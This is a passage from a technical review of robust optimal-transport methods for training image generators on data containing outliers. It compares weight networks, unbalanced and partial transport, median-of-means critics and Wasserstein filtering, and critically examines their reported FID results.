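At the recommended budget, 2ρ equals ε/(1 − ε), so the square root is √(ε²) = ε. The two terms in k then cancel, and the factor is 1 however far away the outliers are. A smaller budget removes only part of the outliers' effect. For ε = 5% and k = 10, the factor is 1.5 with no budget and 1.19 with ρ = 0.01.

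The proof considers only plans that mix two others, one for the clean data and one for the outliers. The budget allows any outlier share β with (β − ε)² ≤ 2ρε(1 − ε), and the smallest such β gives the bound.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, which a measure that returned 0 for every pair of distributions would also satisfy. So it shows that outliers can't make a good generator look bad, but not that a generator with a low robust distance is good. The robust distance is 0 for any generator that reproduces the data under some permitted reweighting, even if the generator leaves out a genuine group and keeps the outliers.

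When ε is unknown, Balaji and colleagues suggest choosing ρ on a validation set, which would have to be clean. Without one, they suggest computing the robust distance for several values of ρ and choosing the value at which the distance stops falling steeply. Such a bend was visible in their test on two-dimensional Gaussian data with 5% outliers.

### Results on contaminated and clean images

In the CIFAR-10 experiments with planted digits or noise, the FID of the robust model stayed roughly level as the share of outliers grew, unlike that of the unmodified Wasserstein GAN. One test with digits varied the budget:

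| Budget ρ | Share it could remove completely | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 37.5 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 34.7 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 31.9 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 29.9 |
| 0.15 | 23% | 30.2 |

Even a budget of 0.01 helped, and setting the budget somewhat too high did little harm. Whether 29.9 is a full recovery depends on which of the two networks the test used, because their clean scores in the next table differ so much.

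The weights are more direct evidence. After training on a mix of photographs and digits, the digits' weights were clearly lower than the photographs', with well-separated histograms. Balaji and colleagues also applied the method to the folder of sketches that contains stray pictures. The non-sketches had the lowest weights, and the robust model generated only pictures that looked like sketches. This was judged by eye, but nobody had planted those outliers, whereas digits on a plain black background are about the easiest outliers to tell from photographs.

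On clean data the weight network made little difference:

| Clean data and network | Unmodified | Weight network, ρ = 0 | Weight network, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 28.46 | 29.11 | 29.45 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 21.73 | 21.98 | 21.57 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 15.60 | 15.61 | 15.32 |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. With a budget of 0, every weight should be 1 and the first two models should be equivalent, so the difference of 0.65 between them in the first row roughly indicates the noise. Because the robust model is no better than the original on clean images, its advantage on contaminated ones must come from handling the outliers. Nietert and colleagues have since rerun the method alongside one of their own.

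### Rare images are hard to generate too

Balaji and colleagues conclude from the clean scores that the model dropped no modes (distinct kinds of picture). A budget of 0.3 would let it drop 37.5% of the data, more than three of the ten classes of CIFAR-10. An FID of 21.57 makes it unlikely that whole classes disappeared, but it is much weaker evidence that no small groups did.

To see why, take a single feature again, with 98% of the clean images on a standard bell curve and 2% in a genuine group of equal width centred 3 standard deviations away. A generator that leaves out the whole group has an FID of about 0.011, far less than the variation between training runs. If the group were 5% of the data and 10 standard deviations away, leaving it out would give an FID of 2.2, the same as copying an equally large and distant group of outliers. FID can therefore detect that a distant group is missing,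 provided that the clean reference images include it, but it barely changes when a small group close to the rest is missing.

The CelebA experiment is a better test because it measures a minority group's share of the output. When men made up 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training faces, a classifier labelled 4.8%, 7.8%, 10.1% and 21.5% of the robust model's faces as men. The unmodified model's shares were nearly the same, with the largest difference at the 10% level, where its share was 12.2%. So the weight network did not remove the men, though the classifier's errors make the comparison less reliable at the lowest percentages.

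This result fits the theory, which predicts that the model will lose images that are far from the others, whether or not they are rare. Men's faces are not far from women's in pixel terms. The experiment did not include the difficult case, a group that is both rare and unlike the rest, such as a few X-rays of an unusual fracture among thousands of healthy bones. Balaji and colleagues accept that the model could drop rare modes and suggest looking at the images with the lowest weights. This is sensible because a person can often tell a rare picture from a wrong one, even if the objective doesn't separate them.

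### Building the weights into the loss

Choi, Choi and Kang (2023), in *Generative Modeling through the Semi-dual Formulation of Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, showed that the instability came from that particular two-function dual and its implementation. Their model needs only a generator and one scoring network. They keep one of the two scoring functions, v, and replace the other with its c-transform, the best value that v allows at each point. The generator supplies this transform. It receives noise x with as many numbers as a picture and learns to return a picture T(x) that minimises

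τ‖x − T(x)‖² − v(T(x))

that is, a picture that scores highly without lying too far from its noise. The scoring network in turn minimises

E[Ψ(v(T(x)) − τ‖x − T(x)‖²)] + E[Ψ(−v(y))], with y a real image

The function Ψ depends on the penalty. For ordinary, balanced transport, Ψ(s) = s. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty, Ψ(s) = eˢ − 1, so the gradient from a real image is multiplied by e to the power −v(y). An image with a score of 0 has a weight of 1, and one with a score of 2 has a weight of 0.14. This factor replaces Balaji and colleagues' weight network, so training doesn't need a third network.

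Choi and colleagues prove that the divergences caused by reweighting add up to at most τ times the squared-distance transport cost between noise and images. This bound is weak for images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and their squared distance from unit-variance noise is roughly 3,000 even under the best transport plan. At τ = 0.001, a setting that worked well, the bound is therefore about 3. The divergences would total only 2 if no mass were transported at all, so the bound rules nothing out, and the case for the model has to rest on experiments.

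For the outlier test they added 500 MNIST digits to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, about 1%. They compared the unbalanced model with a balanced one that used the same kind of network:

| | Clean CIFAR-10 | With 1% digits |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced transport | 7.68 | 13.82 |
| Unbalanced transport | 2.97 | 4.56 |

The balanced model produced flawed photographs, as well as digits on red or blue backgrounds. About 0.2% of the unbalanced model's output resembled digits, a fifth of their share in the training data. The contaminated scores cover only the generated images that look like CIFAR-10, so they measure damage to the photographs and leave out any digits. Contamination damaged both models' photographs. The unbalanced model's clean score varied by only 0.07 between runs, so its rise of 1.59 isn't noise.

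The unbalanced model is clearly less sensitive to outliers, but the difference is smaller than the gap in final scores, because it was already much better on clean data. Its FID rose by 54%, compared with 80% for the balanced model. A variant that relaxed only the data side, which contains the outliers, scored 7.53 on clean images, hardly better than balanced transport, so most of the gain on clean images requires relaxing the noise side as well. Choi and colleagues attribute the gain to steadier training, in which the scoring network learns more from real images it scores too low and less from those it already scores well. The balanced model also needed a gradient penalty to train at all, with an FID of 152 without one, while the unbalanced model did not.

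A practical drawback is that τ controls several things at once. The FID stayed below 5 for τ between 0.0005 and 0.002, but exceeded 20 at 0.0001 and 0.005. When τ was too small, the pictures became repetitive, and when it was too large, they were noisy. A user can derive ρ from the share of outliers, but there is no such rule for τ.

Few others have used this formulation for generative models. *Fast and Large-Scale Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) suggests that researchers avoided it because it seemed poorly conditioned, meaning that a gradient step suited to one direction is far too large or small for another. The paper disputes the view that unbalanced transport is unsuited to gradient methods.

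*Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps* extends the model to class labels. Outliers matter more in this setting because each class has fewer images to outweigh them. In the paper's test with 1% outliers around two circles of points, the unbalanced model's error (in thousandths) stayed between 0.047 and 0.070 wherever the outliers were. The balanced model's error was 0.084 with the nearest outliers and 0.205 with the farthest.

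The paper has no such test on images. On clean CIFAR-10, the unbalanced version had an FID of 5.30 and the balanced version had 33.04. With a schedule that gradually tightens the match to the data, the unbalanced version had an FID of 3.71. The researchers suggest that the balanced version may have failed because it is sensitive to outliers. Unstable training seems a more likely cause, given how much the balanced model of Choi and colleagues depended on its penalty.

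### Uneven batches instead of wrong images

Two generators from 2026 relax the transport problem because the mix of pictures varies by chance from batch to batch, not because of bad data. Both build on W-Flow, a one-step generator. Its training procedure moves each generated picture a little towards the real ones according to a transport plan, then trains the network to make that move. The plan covers one batch at a time. If a collection is half cats and half trucks, a batch of 64 real pictures will often have an uneven split, such as 36 cats and 28 trucks. If the generated batch has 32 of each, a balanced plan has to move four generated trucks towards cats.

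Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Unbalanced W-Flow*, relax both sides of the plan. They prove that when two such groups lie far apart, the balanced plan's error from uneven batches grows with the distance between them, while the unbalanced plan's error stays bounded. Each error is measured against that method's own ideal, so the proof doesn't show that the unbalanced plan produces better images. In their experiments it did, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, and the improvement was largest without class labels.

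In contrast, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, keep every generated picture at full weight and relax only the real side, as Balaji and colleagues did. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, this improved the FID from 1.53 to 1.46 with the same network, and their largest model reached 1.22. Relaxing both sides strongly gave worse results than balanced transport. This differs from what Choi and colleagues found, so which side to relax seems to depend on the rest of the training method.

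The model of Shen and colleagues would not protect much against outliers. They run the plan in both directions and average the two, so every real image keeps at least half of its weight. On ImageNet the weights in one direction ranged only from 0.92 to 1.03. Their results are a reason for caution about the older ones, since relaxed transport can improve the FID even on clean data. A method tested only on contaminated images may owe part of its advantage to this effect. *Euclidean Distance-Based Flow Matching* (2026) replaces a squared loss with an unsquared one and uses no weights. It guards against this problem by checking that both losses reach similar FIDs on clean CIFAR-10 before comparing them on contaminated versions.

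### The same score with the opposite use

Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction from a noise sample to a real image, and the trained model follows these directions from noise to a new image. Unbalanced transport can pair the noise samples with the images. Much of this work concerns cells, whose total mass changes as they divide and die. *WFR-MFM* (2026) develops a fast version for such data, and *Simulation-free Unbalanced Dynamic Optimal Transport with General Growth Penalty* (2026) allows other penalties on growth and loss. *ESFM* (2026) places an earlier method of this kind within a more general framework. None of these was designed to keep wrong images out of an image generator.

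The most informative study on images is *Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation*, in which Song, Gim and Choi (2025) try to generate rare classes better. For each image they compute s, the weight that an unbalanced transport plan gives it divided by its weight in the data. They prove that flow matching on such plans learns the reweighted distribution, so images with a low s become even rarer. Dividing each image's loss by s restores the original distribution, and dividing by a higher power, sᵏ, makes rare images more common than in the data.

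They trained on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 100 or 1,000 times as many images as the smallest, and scored the output against test sets with the same imbalance:

| FID | CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | CIFAR-10, 1,000 to 1 | CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | CIFAR-100, 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching | 14.57 | 17.54 | 25.55 | 31.86 |
| Unbalanced plan | 14.25 | 18.13 | 25.33 | 31.83 |
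| Unbalanced plan, loss divided by sᵏ | 11.03 | 12.84 | 15.37 | 18.40 |

By the theorem, the second model should produce fewer images of rare classes than the first, yet their FIDs are almost the same. Recall, which measures how much of the real data a model covers, was 0.29 for both on CIFAR-10 at 100 to 1. Either the plan shrank the rare classes only slightly or these scores don't reflect the change. Counting the images of each class in the output would settle the question. Song and colleagues did this for ordinary flow matching and for their own model, whose class shares were about twice as accurate. They did not include the plain unbalanced plan in that comparison.

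Giving the rare classes more weight did improve FID. The best power was about 10, although in theory a power of 1 is enough to restore the data distribution. In theory, a power of 10 makes images with s = 0.9 about 2.6 times as common, relative to images with s = 1, as they are in the data. The benefit of such a strong correction suggests that flow matching neglects rare classes even without an unbalanced plan. However, precision on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.71 to 0.62, while recall rose to 0.41.

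A low weight thus marks an image that is hard to reach. Balaji and colleagues suppress such images, while Song and colleagues use nearly the same signal to make them more common, even though they describe images with very low s as outliers. If their training set had contained stray digits, dividing by sᵏ would have made the digits more common along with the rare classes.

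## Can the critic's loss be changed so that a few images cannot dominate it?

Yes, adding a penalty on the critic's highest score for a real image lets the model ignore a chosen share of the training set. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 5% noise images, this lowered the FID from 31.4 to 18.9. The researchers who proposed the penalty ran that test themselves, and they didn't report results for the same models trained on clean data. Two other options are to replace the average score with a median or to limit how far apart scores can be. None of these changes needs a third network, unlike Balaji and colleagues' method.

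These changes all address one weakness. The critic's loss depends on the training images mainly through their average score, and a single extreme score can shift that average by any amount.

### The median of several averages

*When OT meets MoM* uses the median of means, a method from the 1980s. It estimates an average by splitting the numbers at random into K blocks, averaging each block and taking the median of the K results. Suppose the critic's scores for nine images are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 and 50. The plain average is 7.3. Splitting the scores in order into three blocks of three gives averages of 2, 2 and 18, and the median is 2 because the 50 affects only the third block.

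In the resulting GAN, a critic step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones.
2. Split the real batch at random into K blocks, and compute the critic's average score for each block.
3. Find the block with the median score, and adjust the critic's weights using only that block and the generated images.

The critic's loss still uses the ordinary average of its outputs over the generated images, since these are not contaminated. The generator's update is unchanged, and the critic's weights are clipped as in the original Wasserstein GAN.

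The method works as long as most blocks are clean. In the worst case every outlier lands in a different block, so K has to be more than twice the number of outliers. But K can't exceed the number of images either, and larger blocks give more accurate averages. The researchers choose a value between the two limits:

K = √(2ε) × n, rounded up

where n is the number of images. This is the geometric mean of the smallest safe number of blocks, 2εn, and the largest possible one, n. With 5% outliers and a batch of 128, it gives 41 blocks of about 3 images each, while the bare minimum would be 13 blocks of about 10.

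With blocks of three, about 86% of the blocks contain no outlier. If the outliers all score very highly, the median block is at about the 58th percentile of the clean blocks. For scores that follow a bell curve, this is an error of about 0.12 standard deviations, however extreme the outliers are. With the plain average, outliers that score 10 standard deviations above the rest cause an error of 0.5 standard deviations, and the error keeps growing with their score.

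The drawback is that the critic learns from 3 real images per step instead of 128. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so here it is about 6.5 times larger than with the full batch. The critic also has to score the whole batch to find the median block, which the researchers say adds significantly to the computation. Choosing the median block also excludes blocks with unusual but genuine images, for the same reason it excludes blocks with outliers.

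Fewer blocks than the rule specifies are sometimes enough, because several outliers often share a block, which leaves more of the other blocks clean. In a test on 500 points in a plane, including 50 outliers scattered over a wide area, about 70 blocks were enough to recover the critic's estimate for clean data. The worst-case condition requires more than 100 blocks, and the rule specifies 224.

The theoretical guarantee requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the data, for instance in proportion to the square root of n. At that rate, if a collection of 10,000 images with 500 outliers grew to a million images, it could contain no more than 5,000 outliers, which would cut their share from 5% to 0.5%. This condition is hard to meet in practice because images gathered from the same source usually keep about the same share of bad ones. Nietert and colleagues point out that if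 the share stays fixed and the outliers arrive at random, the estimate converges to the ordinary W1 of the contaminated data. For example, when the blocks grow with the data, every block ends up with nearly the same share of outliers, so the median block is as contaminated as the rest. In a GAN the batch size is fixed, so this limit matters less than the noise from small blocks.

The image experiments are weak evidence. The researchers trained a plain Wasserstein GAN and the median version with 1.5% outliers, using 4 blocks, and scored 50,000 generated images against the real test images:

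| | Plain Wasserstein GAN | Median of means |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with noise pictures | 57 | 55.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST with sandals | 13.8 | 13.2 |

They don't report how much the scores vary between runs. When Lucic and colleagues retrained a clipped Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10 many times, its FID varied by about 2.3, twice the difference in the first row. Their average on clean data was 55.2, so 1.5% of noise may have worsened the FID only slightly, leaving little for even a perfect remedy to improve. The sample pictures are more persuasive, because the noise that the plain model copied is apparently absent from the median version's output.

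### Leaving part of the data unmatched

Partial transport finds the cheapest plan that moves only a share 1 − ε of the goods, so the orders that are most expensive to fill stay unfilled. It can still be computed as an ordinary transport problem by adding a dummy warehouse that supplies a share ε and a dummy factory that orders a share ε. Shipping to or from a dummy is free, but nothing may be shipped from the dummy warehouse to the dummy factory.

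Nietert and colleagues worked out what this does to the critic. For W1 the dual problem becomes

max over 1-Lipschitz f: E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] − 2ε × max|f|

which is the usual objective minus 2ε times the critic's largest absolute score. The reason is that leaving goods out on one side costs the same as adding them on the other. The plan may therefore add a weight ε wherever it likes to both the real and the generated distribution. Given a critic, the best place to add real weight is where the score is lowest, and the best place to add generated weight is where it is highest. Together these reduce the gap by ε times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so we can centre the scores on zero, and the difference is then twice the largest absolute score.

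This version can also ignore a share of the generated images. For a GAN, the researchers relax only the data side, as Balaji and colleagues do, so the plan may drop training images but not generated ones. The weights of the remaining training images are rescaled to sum to 1. The loss for this one-sided version takes three steps to derive.

For a fixed critic, the plan makes the gap in scores as small as possible by dropping the share ε of real images with the highest scores. (A minimax theorem allows us to choose the images after the critic without changing the answer.) The critic therefore maximises the average score of the remaining real images minus the average score of the generated ones.

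Let t be the score at which the cut falls. If we lower every score above t to t, the critic is still 1-Lipschitz, the average over the remaining real images is the same, and the average over the generated images cannot rise. So capping the scores at t never worsens the critic's loss.

For a critic that is flat at the top, every dropped image scores exactly max f. The total score of the remaining images is then E[f(x)] − ε × max f, and dividing by their share gives their average. The objective is

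max over 1-Lipschitz f: (E[f(x)] − ε × max f) / (1 − ε) − E[f(gθ(z))]

If a critic is not flat at the top, this formula gives a value no higher than the true one, because the dropped images score at most max f. The maximum over critics is therefore correct.

The last term has to be subtracted, but *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* adds it, both in this formula and in the general version in its appendix. A simple case shows that the plus sign is a misprint. Suppose 95% of the real data is at 0 and 5% is at 10, and the generator outputs only 0. Dropping the 5% at 10 leaves a perfect match, so the distance should be 0. If the critic scores 0 at the first point and a at the second, with a between 0 and 10, the formula above gives 0.05a/0.95 − 0.05a/0.95 = 0. With a plus sign, the formula gives up to 1.05, more than twice the ordinary W1 of 0.5. The critic could also increase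 the objective without limit by raising all its scores by the same amount. The earlier paper by Nietert and colleagues subtracts the term in its formula, its update rule and its one line of PyTorch code.

### What the extra term does during training

In practice the maximum is taken over the real images in the batch. With a batch of 64 and ε set to 0.25, as in the researchers' first experiment, the loss pushes each real image's score up with a weight of 1/64, but also pushes the highest score down with a weight of 16/64. The net push on the highest-scoring image is therefore downward, and fifteen times as strong as the upward push on any other real image. Once its score falls below another image's, the next step pushes that other image's score down instead. This keeps the highest scores at a common level, so the critic becomes flat there and does not push the generator towards those images.

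The change adds almost no computing time, because the critic has already scored every image in the batch. The generator's loss stays the same apart from a constant factor.

The extra term conflicts somewhat with the gradient penalty, which is still part of the loss. The extra term needs the critic to be flat over the outliers, while the usual two-sided penalty discourages flat stretches. A penalty that applies only to slopes above 1 would seem a better fit. Nietert and colleagues report that their duality result holds under many kinds of regularisation, and that a similar result holds when the critic is a neural network of limited size. These results are useful because trained critics are far from the ideal ones, but they don't show which term has more influence when the two conflict.

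Partial transport also limits how much weight an image can gain. After it discards a share ε of the data, no remaining image counts for more than 1/(1 − ε) times its original weight, or about 1.05 times when ε is 5%. The weight network has no such limit, and with the budget that Balaji and colleagues recommend for 5% outliers, it could in principle give a group that makes up 0.1% of the data about eight times its proper weight.

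### Choosing the share to drop

The user has to set ε. If it is too small, some outliers remain and their effect still grows with their distance. If it is too large, the critic also flattens out over genuine images. In the experiments with 20% outliers, the researchers set ε to 25%, so after removing all the outliers the loss can still drop another 5% of the training set, which is one in sixteen of the clean images. These would be the clean images with the highest scores, which are the hardest for the generator to imitate.

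When the share of outliers is unknown, Nietert and colleagues, like Balaji and colleagues, look for a bend in the transport cost as the plan is allowed to drop more of the data. Suppose all generated images are at 0, 95% of the data are clean and at 1, and the other 5% are outliers at 10. The full cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. Each percentage point of the data that the plan drops saves 0.1 until the outliers are gone and 0.01 after that, so the bend is at 5%, the share of outliers.

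They prove that the bend appears at the right place if the outliers are farther from the clean and generated images than any two of those are from each other. Pictures of noise among photographs don't meet this condition when distance is measured in pixels, so dropping a noise image lowers the Wasserstein distance hardly more than dropping a photograph. A trained critic can easily tell the two apart because it responds to patterns and not just to pixel distance. That is probably why the method can work on images, but it also means the theory explains only part of the result.

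### A ceiling on the scores

Instead of penalizing the critic's high scores, one can limit the range of its scores. Requiring the critic to be 1-Lipschitz, with scores that differ by at most c, is equivalent to ordinary optimal transport with the distance ‖x − y‖ replaced by min(‖x − y‖, c). This capped distance is itself a valid distance, so Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality applies to it. A function is 1-Lipschitz for the capped distance exactly when it is 1-Lipschitz for the original distance and its values differ by at most c.

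In 2021 Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues also arrived at this kind of transport, by letting the plan change the data with a penalty proportional to the amount changed. Moving an image farther than c then has the same transport cost as deleting it in one place and creating it in another. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* builds its estimators on the same distance and derives the limit on the critic's scores.

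The ceiling and partial transport treat outliers differently, as the case of 5% outliers and a generator that reproduces the clean data perfectly shows. These are the distances that such a generator is left with, so they are also what it could save by copying the outliers:

| | Outliers at 10 | Outliers at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary W1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| No route costs more than 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plan may drop 2% of the data | 0.31 | 3.1 |
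| Plan may drop 5% of the data | 0 | 0 |

The ceiling limits the outliers' effect even when their number is unknown, but it never reduces that effect to zero, so a flexible generator still does better by copying them. With partial transport and a large enough ε, copying them gives no benefit.

A ceiling on the transport cost can also bring back the problem that W1 was meant to solve. In the example of two parallel segments separated by a gap of θ, if the ceiling c is smaller than the gap, the distance is c whatever the gap, so the generator gets no gradient. The ceiling therefore has to be higher than the distance the generator must cover at the start of training, yet low enough to limit the effect of outliers. When the outliers are noise images among photographs, there may be no such value. Partial transport avoids this problem because, after a share of one segment is dropped, the rest must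 still cross the whole gap, so the one-sided distance remains θ.

There is also less evidence that ceilings work on images. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* leaves Mukherjee and colleagues' GAN out of its comparison because the GAN did not appear to scale to high-dimensional image data.

### Tests of partial transport on images

Nietert and colleagues first trained two Wasserstein GANs with the gradient penalty on a mixture of 80% MNIST digits and 20% uniform noise. The models were identical except that one had the extra term, with ε set to 0.25. After 125,000 batches of 64 images, the standard model produced noise as well as digits, and noise was much rarer in samples from the model with the extra term.

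They repeated the experiment with StyleGAN2 on a harder mixture of 80% faces from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, and 20% MNIST digits. The result was similar after 100,000 batches of 32 images. In both experiments they changed only the loss in existing code, kept the default settings, chose the number of batches in advance and showed unfiltered output. This is good evidence that the change is easy to make and works beyond the simplest networks.

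But they judged the results from sample pictures and reported neither an FID nor a count of the outliers. They also didn't report whether any kinds of digit or face became rarer, although the loss could have dropped one clean image in sixteen. A classifier would have made this easy to check for the digits.

The follow-up paper puts three methods side by side. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* adds 2,632 pictures of uniform noise to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which makes 5% of the total, and trains each model for 100,000 batches of 128. The control is Balaji and colleagues' code with the weight network switched off. The partial transport model is this control with the extra term and ε at 0.07. The weight network and the median of means run from their own published code with default or recommended settings. The FIDs against clean CIFAR-10 are:

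| Batches | Partial transport | Weight network | Median of means | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 38.61 | 60.92 | 58.19 | 59.19 |
| 60,000 | 22.08 | 35.49 | 49.64 | 39.08 |
| 100,000 | 18.87 | 30.44 | 40.81 | 31.40 |

The comparison between partial transport and the control is the most reliable, because the two models differ only in the loss. The table shows a single run of each, but a lead of 12.5 points is far too large to be chance, because when Lucic and colleagues retrained their gradient-penalty model on CIFAR-10, its FID varied by only about 0.9.

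The lead fell from 20.6 points after 20,000 batches to 17.0 after 60,000, so part of it may come from faster learning that the control would eventually match. But the lead stayed between 35% and 43% of the control's score throughout, and neither model had levelled off by the end. A longer run would show whether the gap closes.

A larger problem is that there is no clean control. The final score of 18.87 is much better than the 28.46 that Balaji and colleagues published for the same type of network on clean CIFAR-10, and protection from noise alone shouldn't make a model better than one trained on clean images. The gap may exist because FIDs are generally lower in this rerun of their code. The extra term may instead improve the generator in general, for instance by restraining the critic's most extreme scores. That wouldn't be surprising, since unbalanced transport improved the scores of Choi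 and colleagues' model on clean data.

The weight network beat the control by only 1 point, about the size of the variation between runs, and was slightly worse than the control after 20,000 batches. In Balaji and colleagues' own experiments, though, it kept the FID roughly level as they added noise. Perhaps the recommended settings didn't suit this mixture, or the network needs more careful tuning than its inventors' results suggest. The partial transport model also had an ε close to the true share of outliers, which a user with an unexamined collection wouldn't know. A single set of runs by the developers of a rival method isn't enough to conclude that the weight network doesn't work.

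The median of means did worse than the control, but we can't tell why from the table because its model has a different architecture. According to the follow-up, the architecture is probably part of the reason. The number of blocks may also have contributed. If the code used 4 blocks, as in the original experiments, each block had 32 images and about four in five blocks contained noise. The median block would then usually be contaminated, so the method couldn't have worked as intended.

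The researchers call for a more detailed study of the settings. A useful study would begin by training the control and the partial transport model on the 50,000 clean images. Each run took them about 12 hours on one graphics card, so these two runs would take about a day and give a first estimate of how much of the 12.5 points comes from resistance to noise.

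## Is it better to remove suspect images before training?

Removing suspect images before training is sometimes better. Filtering works well when the wrong images are easy to recognise, but the evidence that it produces a better generator is mixed. Its main advantage is that it works with any model. The robust objectives change what a critic learns from, so they do not apply to diffusion models, which have no critic. Protecting a diffusion model during training requires a different loss, such as the one in *RDDPM* (2025), a method for finding defects in photographs. Ordinary diffusion models fail at that task when their training data are contaminated. A filter does not change the loss and runs only once, and a person can check the removed images before training starts.

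The drawback is that a filter has only the collection itself to work from, whereas a weight network learns while the generator trains and can respond to what the generator already makes. The generator also never trains on images that the filter removes.

### The subset farthest from the whole

Xu, Chen and Huang's *Wasserstein Filtering* uses optimal transport to filter images. The user supplies ε, the share of images to remove, and the filter keeps the subset whose distribution is farthest in W1 from that of the full collection. This favours removing outliers, because removing a distant image changes the distribution more than removing a typical one does.

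Suppose the data are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and the filter must drop one of them. If it drops the 20, the W1 distance between the remaining four and the full set is 3.7, because a fifth of the weight must move from the low numbers to 20. Dropping any other number gives a W1 between 1.1 and 1.3. The filter drops the 20 because removing it gives the largest distance.

The full collection is a mixture of the kept images K and the dropped images D, so the formula for a contaminated mixture applies here too:

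W1(full collection, K) = ε × W1(D, K)

The filter splits the collection into two groups of fixed size that are as far apart as possible, and discards the smaller one. Like the weight network, it does not distinguish wrong images from unusual ones.

Because it compares whole groups, the filter can find outliers that aren't at the edge of the data. In one test, the clean points formed two circles, one inside the other, and the outliers, 15% of the data, formed a tight cluster between them. The researchers measured detection by the chance that an outlier ranks as more suspect than a clean point, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best version of their filter scored 0.99. Deep Isolation Forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, scored 0.05 because it flagged the clean points on the outer circle.

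### Searching with weights

A large collection has too many subsets to try them all, so the researchers give each of the n images a weight between 0 and 1/((1 − ε)n), with the weights adding up to 1. They adjust the weights step by step to increase the distance between the weighted collection and the full one, then discard the εn images with the lowest weights.

This search can end in the wrong place. The distance is 0 when all weights are equal, and it grows whichever way they move. If the 20 in the example starts with slightly more weight than the others, the search can push its weight up to the limit of ¼ and drop the 0 instead. That gives a W1 of 1.3, and no small change to the weights increases it. The researchers reduce this risk by averaging the results of several random starts. Their convergence theorem shows only that the search settles where the slope is small, which is also true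 of the wrong answer.

They describe three versions of the filter:

- The leave-one-out version skips the weights. It removes one image at a time and measures how far the collection moves. This misses outliers that form a cluster, since removing one member hardly matters while its neighbours remain. It also took more than 24 hours on 70,000 images.
- The Sinkhorn version rewards plans that spread their mass over many routes, which allows a fast algorithm to find the plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the transport table. It compares every image with every other, which for 70,000 images means 4.9 billion distances. Special software can avoid storing them all at once, but the amount of work still grows with the square of the collection's size.
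- The sliced version projects the images onto random lines, where sorting is enough to compute W1, and averages the results. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of images. However, images with more pixels need more lines, because most random lines miss the direction in which the outliers differ.

### The experiment with masked digits

To test the filters on image generation, the researchers used all 70,000 MNIST digits and DDPM, the 2020 diffusion model. They damaged 5% or 15% of the digits by masking a random quarter of the image or turning its top half white. They trained the model with and without filtering and computed the FID against undamaged digits. They also ran the filters on undamaged data, with ε set to 5%, to measure how much unnecessary filtering worsens the results.

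| Damage | No filter | Sinkhorn filter | Sliced filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (settings for quarter masks) | 12.45 | 10.13 | 11.25 |
| None (settings for half masks) | 12.45 | 16.15 | 13.27 |
| 5%, random quarter | 17.23 | 16.17 | 20.77 |
| 5%, top half | 12.13 | 8.98 | 20.77 |
| 15%, random quarter | 21.13 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| 15%, top half | 14.85 | 5.04 | 4.83 |

At 15% damage, the filtered collections score far better than both the damaged ones and the undamaged one. Their lead over the undamaged one makes no sense if the FID reflects the quality of the data. A perfect filter leaves 59,500 undamaged digits, all of which were also in the full set that scored 12.45. If the researchers chose the digits to damage at random, the filtered set is a random 85% of MNIST, and training on fewer images of the same kind shouldn't make a generator better. DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor (2020) ran this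 control on ImageNet in *Instance Selection for GANs*, and a GAN trained on a random half of the images had an FID of 22.8, slightly worse than the 21.4 for the whole set.

At 5%, the sliced filter identified the damaged digits almost perfectly, with a detection score of 1.00, yet the model trained on the remaining digits had an FID of 20.77. That is worse than the FID without a filter, for both kinds of damage.

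Three training sets in the table are essentially clean. They have 70,000, 66,500 and 59,500 digits, and their FIDs are 12.45, 20.77 and 4.83. Differences of up to 16 points between samples of the same data must come mainly from the training runs, for instance their random starts. Without filtering, the damage raised the FID by at most 8.7 points, and in one case the FID fell slightly. The experiment therefore can't show how much masked digits harm a diffusion model or how much filtering helps.

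The repeated entries could be correct. If the researchers damaged the same digits in both cases and the filter removed exactly those, the remaining training sets were identical, and a fixed random seed would produce the same model. In that case, the three scores of 4.83 come from one training run and the two of 20.77 from another, so the matching scores aren't independent evidence. A variant of the Sinkhorn filter also found the half-masked digits almost perfectly at 5%, and its FID was 16.74. Removing a slightly different set of images therefore seems able to change the score by about 4 points.

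The two rows without damage should also match, because no digit was masked in either. The Sinkhorn filter's scores differ by 6 points because the researchers tuned the filter separately for each kind of damage, so it presumably discarded different genuine digits. A user who doesn't know what is wrong with a collection couldn't tune a filter this way. With this much variation, the table couldn't reveal a moderate effect from filtering clean data, though the researchers conclude that the effect is negligible.

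The detection scores are better evidence for the filter. The sliced version scored 1.00 in all four damaged cases, and the Sinkhorn version scored 1.00 in three and 0.80 in the fourth, quarter masks at 5%. But these outliers are easy to detect, because turning half of a mostly black picture white moves it by almost 20 in pixel distance, while two ordinary digits are about 10 apart. Pictures of noise among photographs would be a much harder test, because they barely stand out in pixel distance.

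### Very rare outliers and many dimensions

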